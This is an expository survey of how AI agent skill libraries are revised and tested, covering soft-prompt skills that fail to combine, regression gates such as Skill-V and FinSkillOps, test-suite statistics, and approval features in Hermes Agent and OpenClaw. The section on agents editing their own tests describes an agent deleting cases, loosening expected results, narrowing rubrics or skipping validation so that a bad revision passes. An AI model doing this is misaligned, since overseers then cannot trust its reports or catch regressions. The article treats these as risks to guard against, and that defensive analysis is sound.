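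A single similarity score can miss the harm that rewriting does to a skill. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between the words in each rewritten skill and those in the model's unaided versions. This distance hardly changed after the fifth rewrite, but the SkillsBench pass rate fell by another 3.7 points. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe that is ruined when 200 grams of butter becomes 800, a change of one character, but is unaffected when "200g" becomes "0.2kg". To handle such cases, they wrote a separate scoring program for each type of document. General similarity measures, including a comparison by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in those programs' scores.

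Comparing meaning item by item is more promising. When Guo and colleagues gave their judging model two identical skills, it marked nothing as lost. When they replaced one with a skill from a different task, it wrongly marked only 1.3% of the items as kept. On rewritten skills, two other models gave the same labels as the judging model 82% and 87% of the time. A reviewer could use these labels to see what a rewrite had dropped, but would still have to decide which losses matter.

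Comparing versions won't reveal a problem in a skill whose text hasn't changed, such as the Flask skill after the new release. Finding it requires a test that runs the skill, like the stored cases in Skill-V and FinSkillOps. However, a skill that has lost a safety rule may still complete every task in such a test.

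## Replacing a skill with one that passes the same test

Even a test that runs a skill can give false reassurance if it runs the skill alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes an experiment in which whatever used a skill mostly stopped working after the skill was replaced with a new version that did the same job and passed the same test. However, the skills in this experiment were neither code nor written instructions.

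### Skills made of numbers

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, then works on those lists. A *soft prompt* is a block of such lists that is learned in training and need not correspond to any words. Each skill in the experiment was a soft prompt of 20 lists. To make one, the researchers gave a model about 100,000 examples and adjusted only those 20 lists, keeping the model itself fixed, until the answers were right. Placing the finished soft prompt before an input makes the model perform the skill's operation.

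Some researchers are building agent skills in similar forms. *SkillSmith* (2026) describes a model that takes in learned blocks, along with text about them, and generates blocks for new tasks. *Parametric Skills* (2026) turns agents' written skills into small sets of extra model weights. Nobody can review such a skill by reading it, so a library's maintainers have to rely on tests.

The experiment's six main skills change strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each pair, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. The operations have no practical use, but a program can check every answer, and the correct intermediate result is always known.

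### Accurate alone, wrong together

The researchers measured each skill's accuracy alone and in combination:

- P(A) is the share of inputs x for which the model, given block A and then x, returns A(x).
- C(A→B) is the share of inputs x for which the model, given block A, block B and then x, returns B(A(x)).

If A is the shift and B is the swap, the only correct combined answer for 26647378 is 66747328. The researchers tested 27 ordered pairs on four small models. They also ran each pair as two separate calls to the model, where the first applied A and wrote out the result, and the second applied B to that result.

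| Model | Both skills in one call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |

The researchers trained each skill three times on each model, and 70 of the 72 resulting blocks scored at least 90% on eight-digit strings when used alone, so weak skills don't explain the low scores in one call. One of the other two blocks almost never worked, which accounts for most of the 7B model's shortfall over two calls.

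Earlier training had taught the models seven built-in operations, such as reversing the digits, and each skill was trained alongside six of them. When a skill was combined with one of those six in a single call, median accuracy was 100%. This suggests that training them together matters, though built-in operations also differ from learned blocks in other ways.

Part of the problem was position. A skill's block normally comes directly before the digits. When the researchers tested blocks without a second skill but left 20 empty positions before the digits, 63 of 66 blocks produced their effect in fewer than 20% of outputs. Retraining the skills with random filler in some of the prompts made them work despite filler, but the median accuracy of pairs on the smallest model was still only 0.3%.

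*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), whose training recipe the experiment follows, gave a more hopeful result, reporting that separately trained skills can combine without further training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reran that paper's test and got similar overall scores, but they depended on the order of the blocks. In one pair, one block moves the last digit to the front and the other replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0, so the correct answer is the same in either order. The model got 12.5% to 13.6% right with the shift first, and 44.0% to 89.8% with the shift second. An average over both orders would hide how unreliable the model is when the shift comes first.

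### The replacement test

Since skills combined well with operations they had trained beside, the researchers tried training them beside each other, then replaced one skill in each pair:

1. They froze the original skills to serve as partners.
2. They retrained each skill beside some of these partners, adjusting only the skill under training until the pair gave correct combined answers.
3. They tested each pair with the same partner blocks they had used in training.
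4. They replaced each partner with a new block for the same operation, made in a separate training run, and repeated the test.

Every retrained skill and every replacement scored at least 90% alone. The table gives the median accuracy of the pairs in one call.

| Partner | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
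| An operation not used in training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The new blocks were made with the same recipe and starting numbers as the old ones, and differed only in the sample of training examples. A regression gate that tested each replacement alone, with a 90% pass mark, would have accepted all of them.

The retrained skills evidently relied on some property of the exact blocks beside them, much as the robot's handover relied on a slow arm. Nobody could have written this property down, because the researchers don't know what it is. In a related study of why pairs fail, they copied the model's internal state from successful runs into failing ones. This helped in 19 of 30 cases on the smaller models, but they found no common mechanism behind the failures.

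In another comparison of two versions of one operation, the researchers trained a block to reverse digits, which the 1.5B model could already do with its built-in operation. The new block scored 100% alone. When the built-in version ran after another skill, at least 96.9% of outputs showed that skill's effect. With the learned version, fewer than 20% did in 16 of 18 cases. A lack of joint training can't fully explain this, because the learned block worked well with a built-in addition operation that it had never been trained with.

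The researchers added the replacement test after seeing earlier results. It covered two small models, one training recipe and two new versions of each partner. The drop is too large to dismiss as noise, but other recipes might produce more interchangeable blocks. The result shows that a replacement can pass a skill's own test without being a safe substitute, but the test didn't measure how often this happens in a library of code or written skills.

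The researchers suggest retesting any skill that was trained alongside one that has been replaced. To do that, a library would have to record which skills were trained together, because function calls and file headers would not show this dependency.

### When a skill's own test is more informative

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between how a skill performs alone and how it performs in combination with others. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, they simulated a two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. Each of the task's four phases had its own controller, and they trained four versions of each. To test a version alone, they let it run the whole task. The four versions for the reaching phase scored 3%, 5%, 27% and 88%. Combinations that used them averaged 11.0%, 17.5%, 36.8% and 72.5%, respectively.

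Their test was closer to a caller's test because it required the controller to complete the whole task. The controllers also differed widely in quality, whereas nearly all the digit skills scored close to 100% when tested alone, leaving little difference for their tests to detect.

Even so, a rule based on the controllers' own scores accepted many bad replacements. Of 48 possible replacements, 24 failed to improve the combination, which the researchers counted as regressions, and the rule accepted 11 of them. Retesting every combination let through 12, because full retesting still allowed drops of up to five percentage points. A mixed rule retested a combination only when the two controllers' own scores differed by less than ten points. It accepted nine regressions with half as many retests, though the improvement over full retesting could be due to chance.

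Qin and colleagues also tried choosing tests by checking which files had changed. This selected no tests when they checked the controllers' source code, which was identical across versions, and every test when they checked the files of learned weights, which always differed. A content hash has the same limitation for learned skills, since it shows that a block has changed but not whether the change matters.

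### Repairing a pair can damage a skill

An agent that finds a failing pair might retrain one of the two skills. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the researchers did this using eight examples of the combined task. Median accuracy for the pairs rose from close to zero to between 4.0% and 52.3%, depending on the model, the training run and which skill they retrained. But the retrained skill's accuracy on its own task fell from near 100% to a median of between 0.9% and 23.0%.

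*Rehearsal* prevented most of this damage. When the researchers added eight examples of the skill's original task to the training, the skill's median accuracy when used alone stayed between 88.9% and 99.0%. However, this doubled the number of examples. When both methods had eight examples in total, repair without rehearsal usually gave the more accurate pair, because all eight examples showed the combined task.

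With more data, a repair could preserve both skills. For one set of skills on each of the three smaller models, 64 combined examples plus rehearsal brought 72 of 81 pairs to at least 90% accuracy. With the largest amounts of data, no skill in these pairs lost more than five points when used alone.

Rehearsal doesn't protect every earlier use of a skill. One built-in operation returns its input unchanged, so adding it after a skill should make no difference. But after a repair with eight combined examples and rehearsal, accuracy on the skill followed by this operation fell by a median of 9.1 to 31.7 points, depending on the model. Testing the repaired skill alone would have missed most of this loss, because its score would usually have been close to the old one.

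Repairs also transferred poorly to new skill pairs. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers retrained the second skill in a pair to follow three or four different first skills, then tested it with a first skill left out of retraining. With 256 combined examples per training pair, accuracy averaged 90.4% with the first skills used in retraining and 10.4% with the new one, compared with 5.7% for the new one without repair. This test covered only one set of skills on one small model.

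Another option is to leave both skills unchanged and train an extra block for each pair. This can't damage the original skills, and one version repaired pairs about as well as editing with rehearsal. But every ordered pair might need its own block, which means up to 30 blocks for six skills and 9,900 for a hundred. When the researchers shared one extra block among several pairs, accuracy on pairs left out of training was at most 10.6%.

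### Written skills in the same prompt

The researchers also tested written skills on records containing a name, a city and a total. They made six skills that each performed one edit, such as abbreviating the given name or doubling the total. Each skill came as both a soft prompt and a SKILL.md file containing a procedure and two worked examples.

On the 7B model, using two written skills in one call produced the right record 70.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for two soft prompts. Using the written skills in separate calls produced the right record 86.9% of the time. Written skills worked best together in the 18 pairs where each skill edited a different field. For 16 of those pairs, one call was about as accurate as two.

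They did much worse when both edits changed the total and the order mattered. For example, adding 5 to a total of 20 and then doubling it gives 50, while doubling first gives 45. On the six pairs of this kind, one call was on average 62.7 points less accurate than two. On the two smaller models, written skills also interfered with each other in most of the pairs that qualified for the test.

Loading unnecessary skills caused further errors. When the prompt contained all six documents instead of the two needed, accuracy on edits to different fields fell from about 92% to about 51%. If an agent loads all its skills together, installing a new one could therefore disrupt an existing combination of two skills without changing the text of either.

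The paper has no replacement test for written skills, so it can't show whether two documents for the same operation are interchangeable. The researchers also didn't build or test an agent. They propose agent-level tests that would keep the goals and the set of skills fixed and would count choosing the wrong skill separately from failing to carry out the right one. After each update, the tests would also recheck combinations that had worked before.

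### Why writing out the intermediate result helps

In one call, the model has to turn 26647378 into 66747328 without writing down the intermediate result, 66473782. In two calls, it writes that result out, and the second skill receives ordinary digits directly after its own block, just as it does when tested alone. That test is then good evidence of how the second skill will perform. If each skill is right at least 90% of the time, the pair should be right at least 80% of the time, provided the first skill's outputs resemble the second skill's test inputs. The same should be true of the replacement blocks, but the researchers ran two calls only with the original skills.

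In an earlier experiment, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions. The models handled new sequences better when they wrote out the result of each step. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) attributes the difficulty of combining functions without written steps to the intermediate value being absent from the model's input. Writing out that value helped models combine functions that had never appeared together in training.

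Models can also fail at two-step reasoning when the facts are in ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model reads three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The model then has to work out a birth year by combining the two kinds of statement. The best models tested, which had eight billion parameters, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models found the intermediate fact but often didn't use it in later layers.

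Two calls also gave the model more computation and took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as one, so the digit experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from writing the result down. The researchers didn't test a single call in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

Skills written as code already pass explicit values to one another, and a program can check those values between steps. But this check covers only the values themselves, so it would miss the robot arm's faster handover.

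## Skill-V and FinSkillOps: accepting an edit only if old cases still pass

Testing one skill on its own can miss a revision's effects elsewhere, so some systems also use a *regression gate*, a rule that accepts a revision only if cases that worked before still pass. Skill-V and FinSkillOps, both from 2026, have such gates. Skill-V checks whether a revised skill's scoring rules still judge old runs correctly, while FinSkillOps answers old questions again with the revised skill in place.

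### Skill-V replays recorded runs

*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns household tasks in ALFWorld and shops in WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent is a small model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful runs. Its library of written skills also changes during training, because a second model can propose new skills and revisions to old ones every five training steps.

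Each skill has a statement of its purpose, a written procedure, a version record and a *rubric*. The rubric lists weighted conditions that a program can check against the record of a run, such as a required step or a forbidden action. A run passes if it meets conditions worth at least 70% of the total weight and violates no condition marked as hard. The program checks only actions and observations, so the agent gets no credit for a step it planned but never took.

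The environment separately reports whether the run succeeded. If the rubric passes a failed run, it may be too lenient, and if it fails a successful run, it may be too strict. Either disagreement can prompt a revision, which must copy the skill's protected constraints exactly.

The gate then applies the old and new rubrics to the same recorded runs and counts four results:

- **TP:** the run succeeded and the rubric passes it.
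- **FN:** the run succeeded but the rubric fails it.
- **FP:** the run failed but the rubric passes it.
- **TN:** the run failed and the rubric fails it.

With N runs in total, it calculates three scores:

Disc = (FP + FN) / N

FNR = FN / (TP + FN)

BAcc = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Disc is the share of runs on which the rubric and the environment disagree. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of successes that the rubric marks as failures. BAcc, or balanced accuracy, averages the rubric's accuracy on successes and on failures, so a rubric can't score well by passing every run when most runs succeed.

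Skill-V accepts a revision only if Disc and FNR don't rise and BAcc doesn't fall. A revision that changes a hard condition must also improve at least one of the three.

### A loop detector that was too strict

One accepted revision changed a skill called Avoid Redundant Rechecks, which discourages the agent from searching the same places again. The skill's rubric counted two identical actions in a row as a loop and marked the run as failed. After a successful run contained such a pair, the second model proposed raising the threshold to three.

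Skill-V compared the two rubrics on 12 runs. BAcc rose from 0.500 with the old rubric to 0.667 with the revised one, which had a Disc of 0.333 and an FNR of 0.667. These figures imply that six runs had succeeded and six had failed. The revised rubric passed two of the successful runs and failed the other ten runs, so Disc = 4/12, FNR = 4/6 and BAcc = ½ · (2/6 + 6/6). The old rubric was stricter and must have failed all 12.

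The accepted rubric therefore still rejects four of six successful runs. The model that writes revisions has a target FNR of at most 0.05, but the gate only requires a new rubric to be no worse than the old one. The gate also compares totals, so a revision can reject a successful run that used to pass if it accepts another that the old rubric rejected.

### What Skill-V leaves untested

Replaying recorded runs can't show how the agent would behave with the revised skill. A revision may reword the procedure the agent reads, but that wording doesn't affect the three scores. The gate could therefore accept a new procedure with an instruction to leave the fridge open.

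New skills become available to the agent before they have a working rubric. By the end of training on ALFWorld, the library had grown from 55 to 205 entries, while the gate had accepted ten revisions.

Skill-V succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of WebShop tasks. The final trained model succeeded on 78.6% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, 89.0% with the starting library and 95.3% with the final one. The changes to the library seem to have helped, although the model had trained with them and may have adapted to them.

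Ma, Qian and colleagues also trained a version without the gate. It accepted 46 revisions, of which nine worsened at least one of the three scores and only 27 would have met all of the gate's conditions. Its success rate was 75.0%, about 20 points lower than with the gate. The gate probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because a version whose library never changed reached only 73.4%, below the 77.6% reported for the same training method with no skills. The paper gives one score for each version, so readers can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

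### FinSkillOps sets three conditions

*FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about the reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its skills are short written instructions with conditions for their use. One instruction is to match the evidence to the fiscal year in the question. FinSkillOps adds the relevant skills to the prompts that break a question into parts and write the final answer. When enough answers fail for the same reason, a model drafts a new skill or revises an old one.

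Let S be the current set of active skills and S′ the set after adding or revising a skill s′. FinSkillOps accepts the change only if:

Acc(S′) > Acc(S), Reg(S′, S) = 0 and FalseTrig(s′) = 0

Acc is the share of correct answers on questions with the type of error that the skill is meant to fix. Reg counts questions in a *protected suite* that the system answered correctly with S but not with S′. FalseTrig counts how often the skill activates on *negative controls*, which are questions outside its scope.

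Because FinSkillOps answers whole questions with every active skill available, this gate can detect a new instruction that interferes with an old one. In a twelve-round study, the researchers used 300 questions to find and fix errors and 200 to monitor progress. The protected suite had 120 questions, including 90 that the system had previously answered correctly and 30 high-risk ones on subjects such as conflicting evidence.

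### The edits that FinSkillOps rejected

FinSkillOps accepted six of 33 proposals. Five others failed on the protected suite, with seven regressions in total. One of the five, Table Row Lock, stopped the system from combining figures across the rows of a table, which some questions require. Another, Multi-Hop Decomposition, helped with its target questions but split simple questions into too many parts and misdirected the search for evidence.

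A skill for combining evidence from several passages took three attempts. The first version cut the errors on its target questions from eight to five but broke a protected answer. The second passed the protected suite, but FinSkillOps held it back because it didn't activate reliably. After the researchers improved the error diagnosis, a third version cut the target errors from eight to two and entered the library.

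Other proposals never reached the full gate. Some duplicated existing skills or addressed errors that were too rare. One would have made the system decline to answer whenever evidence conflicted, although an active skill required it to explain the gap and answer what it could.

Over the twelve rounds, the number of wrong or incomplete answers on the monitoring questions fell from 40 to 25 out of 200. The researchers also changed how the system chose skills and diagnosed errors during this time, so the skills may not account for all of the improvement.

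In a separate comparison, accepted skills raised accuracy on their target questions by an average of 78 percentage points without the protected suite and 62 points with it. But the skills accepted without the suite also broke three protected answers, and the system's overall correctness score was 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale. On two public benchmarks, the overall differences were about 0.1 points and could be due to chance.

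The negative controls missed at least one problem. A calculation skill passed the gate in round 5, but by round 11 it was activating too often on simple questions comparing one year with the next. The researchers narrowed the conditions for using it and left its instructions unchanged.

### GraphSkillAA tests the affected cases, then all of them

*GRAPHSKILLAA* (Shang, Ge and Guo, 2026) uses a dependency graph to decide what to retest. Its system, GraphSkillAA, divides a skill document into small rules, each with separate fields for when to use it, how to use it and what to avoid. Links between rules show which ones require or help others. The model that answers questions also lists the rules and links it used.

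When an answer is wrong, a teacher model compares it with successful answers to similar questions and looks for a fault in a particular field or link. If the answering model failed to follow a good rule, or there is too little evidence, GraphSkillAA changes nothing.

For example, one question asks what type of vessel the *Nautilus* was. The right answer is "submarine", and "ship" is too general. A repair could add a rule that checks how specific an answer is and link it to the rule that identifies the type of answer wanted. GraphSkillAA treats the new rule and its link as one *repair group* and removes both if the repair fails.

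Each repair group first goes through a *Local Gate*, a form of regression test selection. GraphSkillAA retests the questions that prompted the repair, questions whose records mention the edited rule or link, questions with missing or invalid records, and questions similar to these. The group passes only if it fixes more errors than the total of correct answers it breaks and original failures it leaves unsolved. For example, GraphSkillAA rejects a group that fixes three errors, leaves two unsolved and breaks one correct answer, because 3 is not greater than 1 + 2. The system can revise some rejected groups once before discarding them.

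GraphSkillAA then merges the surviving repairs and reruns every question in the pool. In this step, called the *Big Gate*, it keeps the new graph if the merged repairs fix more answers than they break, and otherwise restores the old one.

The full rerun is necessary because the Local Gate misses some effects. Merged repairs had regression rates of 3.0% to 9.9% on questions outside those the Local Gate had selected. Some of these regressions may be random variation, but GraphSkillAA puts every active rule in the prompt, so any edit could affect any question.

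The Big Gate would accept a graph that fixes ten answers and breaks nine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* warns that a library that improves results overall can still break episodes that would succeed without it. If the nine broken answers all came from one caller, that caller might stop working even though the overall score improved. FinSkillOps would reject the edit if any of those nine were in its protected suite.

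GraphSkillAA with GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered 81.5% of general-knowledge questions, 66.7% of research-level mathematics questions and 91.2% of questions about documents. With the original skill document, the figures were 72.5%, 42.2% and 87.7%. The optimization used two to four times as many tokens as SkillOpt, the method it builds on.

Removing the Local Gate lowered accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.9 points on average. Removing the Big Gate lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 points but didn't lower GPT-5.4-mini's. The smaller differences are similar to the spread between repeated runs, so the evidence for the Local Gate is stronger.

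### Replaying checks without a model

Stored cases can go out of date. Ma, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that Skill-V's recorded runs may no longer show correct behavior if an environment's rules change.

*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) studied such changes in four task settings with two models. Skills that had once helped could lower performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raise the cost of a task by nearly 40%. Sometimes a skill saved less work than before but the success rate stayed the same, so a pass-or-fail test would miss the decline.

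Soatto's method, *selective maintenance*, replays checks from earlier successful runs without calling a model. For example, if a skill records the page where a shop keeps its order form, a check could open that page and look for the form. If a replay finds a difference, the system works out whether it conflicts with what the skill has stored, without being told what changed. It then repairs the affected part and validates the update, rebuilding more of the skill if a small repair isn't enough.

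Selective maintenance raised accuracy by up to 67 points and cut the number of steps by up to 37% compared with using the outdated skills. Typical gains may be much smaller.

Checks that don't use a model need little compute, so they can be run often, and a model's randomness can't affect their results. They are better suited to catching problems caused by a changed website than by a reworded instruction, because you have to run a model to see how it interprets new wording.

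### How much a clean pass proves

How reliably a gate catches a harmful revision depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose a revision breaks 2% of a skill's uses, and the regression suite has 60 cases drawn independently from those uses. The chance that all 60 pass is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so the gate catches the revision about 70% of the time.

The same calculation shows how much passing all 60 cases can prove. If a revision breaks a share p of uses, all 60 cases pass with probability (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. A clean pass therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the share of broken uses at about 5%, or one use in 20.

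| Cases in the suite | Chance of catching a revision that breaks 1% of uses | Chance if it breaks 2% | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 45% | 70% | 4.9% |
| 120 | 70% | 91% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% | 1.0% |

FinSkillOps's protected suite of 120 questions is fairly strong by this measure. In smaller trials on two public benchmarks, the suites had 30 and 20 questions, so a revision that broke 2% of uses would have passed more than half the time. PSN's check on restructuring uses three recent tasks and would catch such a revision only about 6% of the time.

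Small losses also add up. After 20 edits that each break an independent 2% of a library's behavior, about 67% of that behavior (0.98^20) remains intact. A gate with 60 cases only slows this decline, because about 30% of such edits still pass. An agent that proposed one a day would get 20 accepted in roughly ten weeks.

To keep 95% of the behavior intact after 20 edits, each edit could break at most about 0.26% of it. A suite would need about 1,170 cases to have a 95% chance of catching an edit that broke that much. A library that changes often therefore needs a much larger suite than one that changes rarely.

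These figures assume independent cases that represent how people and agents really use the skill. Sixty similar questions from one caller give little evidence about other callers. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes how to find some gaps in a test suite by labeling each instruction in a skill according to whether any test exercised it. A maintainer can then add tasks for the untested instructions. The labels can't reveal a condition that nobody wrote down, and even a large suite gives no evidence about safety if it has no safety cases.

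### Cases that pass once and fail the next time

When Guo and colleagues repeatedly tested GPT-5.6-Luna with the same skills, its pass rate had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across full evaluations. If the evaluations are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. A single comparison of an old and a new version could therefore easily hide a three-point regression, or suggest one that doesn't exist.

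The remedy is to run each version several times and compare the averages, but detecting a small effect takes many runs. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to one point would take about 30 full evaluations of each version.

Random failures are a particular problem for a gate that allows no regressions. If 1% of correct answers become wrong by chance, a harmless revision would fail a suite of 90 cases about 60% of the time. FinSkillOps reduces this variation by generating its answers at the least random setting.

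Another option is to rerun the failed cases with both the old and the new version. The number of reruns has to be fixed in advance, because if an agent can keep trying until a case passes, even a badly damaged skill will eventually be accepted.

### Edits that fit the suite

A suite becomes less reliable when an agent uses it repeatedly, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose an agent responds to each rejection by submitting a variant that breaks a different 2% of uses. With 60 independent cases, each variant has about a 30% chance of passing. The chance that at least one variant passes is 65% with three variants and 83% with five.

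The effect is stronger if the agent can see the cases, because it can write instructions that fit them. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares methods that revise a skill for a single task using verdicts from the same program that scores the result. That makes sense if the goal is to solve that task, but the score doesn't measure how the skill would do on others. GraphSkillAA's gates use the same pool of questions that its teacher model uses to find repairs. Its developers measure final accuracy on separate questions, but they don't use those to decide which edits to accept.

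*Held-out cases*, which the editing agent never sees, give a fairer test. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system for analyzing sports data that uses such cases only to measure improvements, check for regressions and choose the final version. FinSkillOps likewise keeps its protected questions out of error diagnosis.

Held-out cases also become less reliable as a test when they are reused, because their results determine which edits survive. FinSkillOps used one protected suite for all twelve rounds. It also scored the monitoring questions after every round, and Ma, Tai and colleagues warn that the results therefore don't show how well the system would do on questions not used in its development.

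A library needs a supply of fresh test cases, perhaps drawn from recent work. Each new batch could be used for one decision and then added to the permanent suite. The main difficulty is that every new case needs a correct answer or another reliable way to judge the result.

### An agent that can edit its own tests

If an agent can edit the regression suite, it can make a bad revision pass by deleting a case or loosening the expected result. It might do this with good intentions, after concluding that the test was wrong.

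Skill-V prevents the most direct version of this, because the environment decides whether a run succeeded. But a revision can narrow when a rubric applies, and runs outside those conditions no longer count. A rubric that was wrong on four of 12 runs could get a perfect score by excluding those four, since the gate requires only that some runs remain. Excluding runs may be right if the skill was never meant for them, so a reviewer would need to see which runs were excluded and why.

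*OpenKAGE* (2026) leaves more to the agent that wrote the skill. A group of agents share their skills, but only the agent that wrote a skill can revise or retire it. A model decides whether a program achieved its purpose and should become a skill, and no independent test confirms the decision. After a revision, the success and failure counts for the current version restart at zero, although the lifetime totals remain. Evidence of a regression then has to come from other agents' failed calls to the skill.

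A validation gate also can't stop a bad edit that bypasses it. When Ma, Tai and colleagues tried SkillOpt on their financial questions, they enabled a second route that let updates skip validation. Accuracy went from 68% to 67% on 100 questions, a difference of one answer, so there's no evidence of real harm. But the same route could have let through a much worse edit.

The suite, its expected results and the rule for accepting edits should therefore be stored where the agent can't write to them, and every update to the library should have to pass through the gate. The agent could still suggest new cases, but someone else would have to approve deleting a case or changing an expected result.

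FinSkillOps was designed to send high-risk or unclear proposals to a financial expert, but the researchers had no expert to review them, so these proposals passed that step by default.

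## Hermes Agent and the fate of an approval after an edit

Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, can hold every change to a skill until its user approves it, but doesn't by default. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent can modify or delete any skill in its library and writes the changes straight into the live files.

The agent may make these edits during a task, when it saves a procedure it has just worked out or corrects one after the user objects. About every ten turns, a background review also looks for lessons in the recent conversation. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, this review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including skills the user wrote by hand or installed from a public registry.

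A user can turn on a setting, `skills.write_approval`, to review changes before they take effect. Hermes then keeps each proposed change in a separate folder, where the user can compare it with the current text and approve or reject it. If the robot arm's library ran in Hermes with this setting on, the engineer would see the default speed in `move_to` going from 0.10 to 0.40 m/s. The comparison would not show `hand_over_to_person`, because that file isn't changing, so the engineer would have to remember that the handover depends on `move_to`.

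### Approving a rewrite without seeing it

In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the approval step by submitting prepared edits to Hermes. The live skill stayed unchanged while an edit awaited approval and after it was rejected. When the researchers approved a malformed file, a structural check blocked it and the old version stayed in place.

But the preview failed for full rewrites. Its code treated a rewrite of the whole file as a search-and-replace with nothing to search for, so valid and malformed rewrites produced the same failed preview. When the researchers approved a valid rewrite anyway, Hermes applied it. A user who did the same would be approving text they hadn't seen. Full rewrites are also the edits most likely to lose an expert's instructions, as the thirty-round experiment showed. The test covered one version of Hermes, and Nous Research may have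 fixed the fault since.

Hermes also keeps a ledger of skill changes, with content hashes of the files before and after each change. The researchers found that its entries had no link to the proposal or to the decision to approve it. An auditor could tell from the ledger alone that a skill's text had changed, but not whether anyone had approved the new text.

Other agent systems have similar gaps. Xia and colleagues rated eight of them, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, on nine responsibilities such as storing skills, enforcing permissions and governing revisions. Fifteen of the 72 ratings were incomplete, and 14 of those concerned recording how skills were used, checking the results, or turning experience into accepted revisions.

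### What Hermes restores, pins and rescans

The ledger is more useful for repairing mistakes. Each entry records whether the background process, the agent in conversation or the user made the change. Hermes also stores the old file contents, so a single command can undo one edit without affecting other skills. But the ledger never blocks an edit, even if Hermes can't write the entry. Once the ledger passes 5 MB, Hermes compacts it and may drop the oldest entries.

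Hermes also has a `pin` command, which stops the agent from deleting a skill and stops the curator, a maintenance process, from archiving it after a period without use. It doesn't bind a skill to a particular version of another skill it calls. One sentence in *Curator* calls pinned skills off-limits to the agent's editing tool, but the section on pinning says the tool refuses only deletion. Edits still go through, so a user who pins an approved skill may later find different instructions under the same name.

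When a user installs a skill from a registry, Hermes scans it for dangerous content and records the scanner's findings with a hash of the files. Before installing a later update, Hermes checks the local copy against that hash. If they don't match, it skips the update to avoid overwriting the user's changes.

Edits by the background review also count as local changes. A small improvement by the agent can therefore stop a skill from receiving updates, including security fixes, until the user forces an update. The recorded scan also covers only the text from before the edit. The user can run `hermes skills audit` to rescan all installed registry skills.

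Skills that come with a code project get a stricter check. The user decides once whether to trust the project's repository, but its skills can change each time someone downloads new code. Hermes therefore scans every project skill before making it available and blocks any that the scanner flags as dangerous. It saves each result under the skill's content hash and rescans the skill if its content changes.

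In this case, an edit voids the scanner's earlier approval but not the user's decision to trust the repository. When a skill changes, the saved result for any skill that uses it also remains valid. The scanner looks for stolen credentials and hidden instructions, so it probably wouldn't flag an edit that makes a robot arm move faster.

### OpenClaw's switch from proposals to undo

OpenClaw, another open-source assistant, used to emphasize review more. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a launch post from June 2026, describes a feature that saved each new or revised skill as a proposal, which the agent couldn't use until somebody applied it. The post justifies the extra step on the grounds that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can repeat the same mistake in later work.

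Each proposed update also recorded the content hash of the skill it would replace, according to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*. If the live skill changed before anyone applied the proposal, the proposal became stale. OpenClaw also tied evaluation results to one specific revision of a proposal and required a new evaluation if the live skill's files had changed. These checks did not cover other skills that the skill being updated used.

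An unofficial guide, also titled *Skill Workshop*, reports that by version 2026.10.4 the default setting let a background review edit the agent's own skills directly, and that a beta release on 15 October then retired the proposals. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation, every change in the current version applies immediately and the user can undo it. An optional mode saves the background review's suggestions as drafts instead.

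OpenClaw limits these edits to skills the agent wrote, whereas Hermes's background review can also edit the user's skills. A handwritten skill in OpenClaw therefore keeps its approved text, but it may still depend on an agent-written skill that changes.

Undo helps only if someone notices a problem, and people have little reason to look for one when a skill changes silently. OpenClaw also keeps only the ten newest saved versions of each skill. If someone approved a skill and the agent then edited it once a day, the eleventh edit would remove the approved text from the history.

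### A new skill after every edit

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule. Once a session starts, the agent can't edit the skills it has loaded. Any attempted edit goes through an approval step, and the system logs the old and new content hashes whether or not the edit is approved. An approved edit counts as a new skill that needs verification before the next session.

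The rule is part of a scheme that gives each skill a verification level. The level determines when the system asks for approval of an irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a payment.

| Level | Evidence about the skill | Irreversible actions that need a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of permitted actions | Those outside the list |
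| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to cause damage | Those outside the list |
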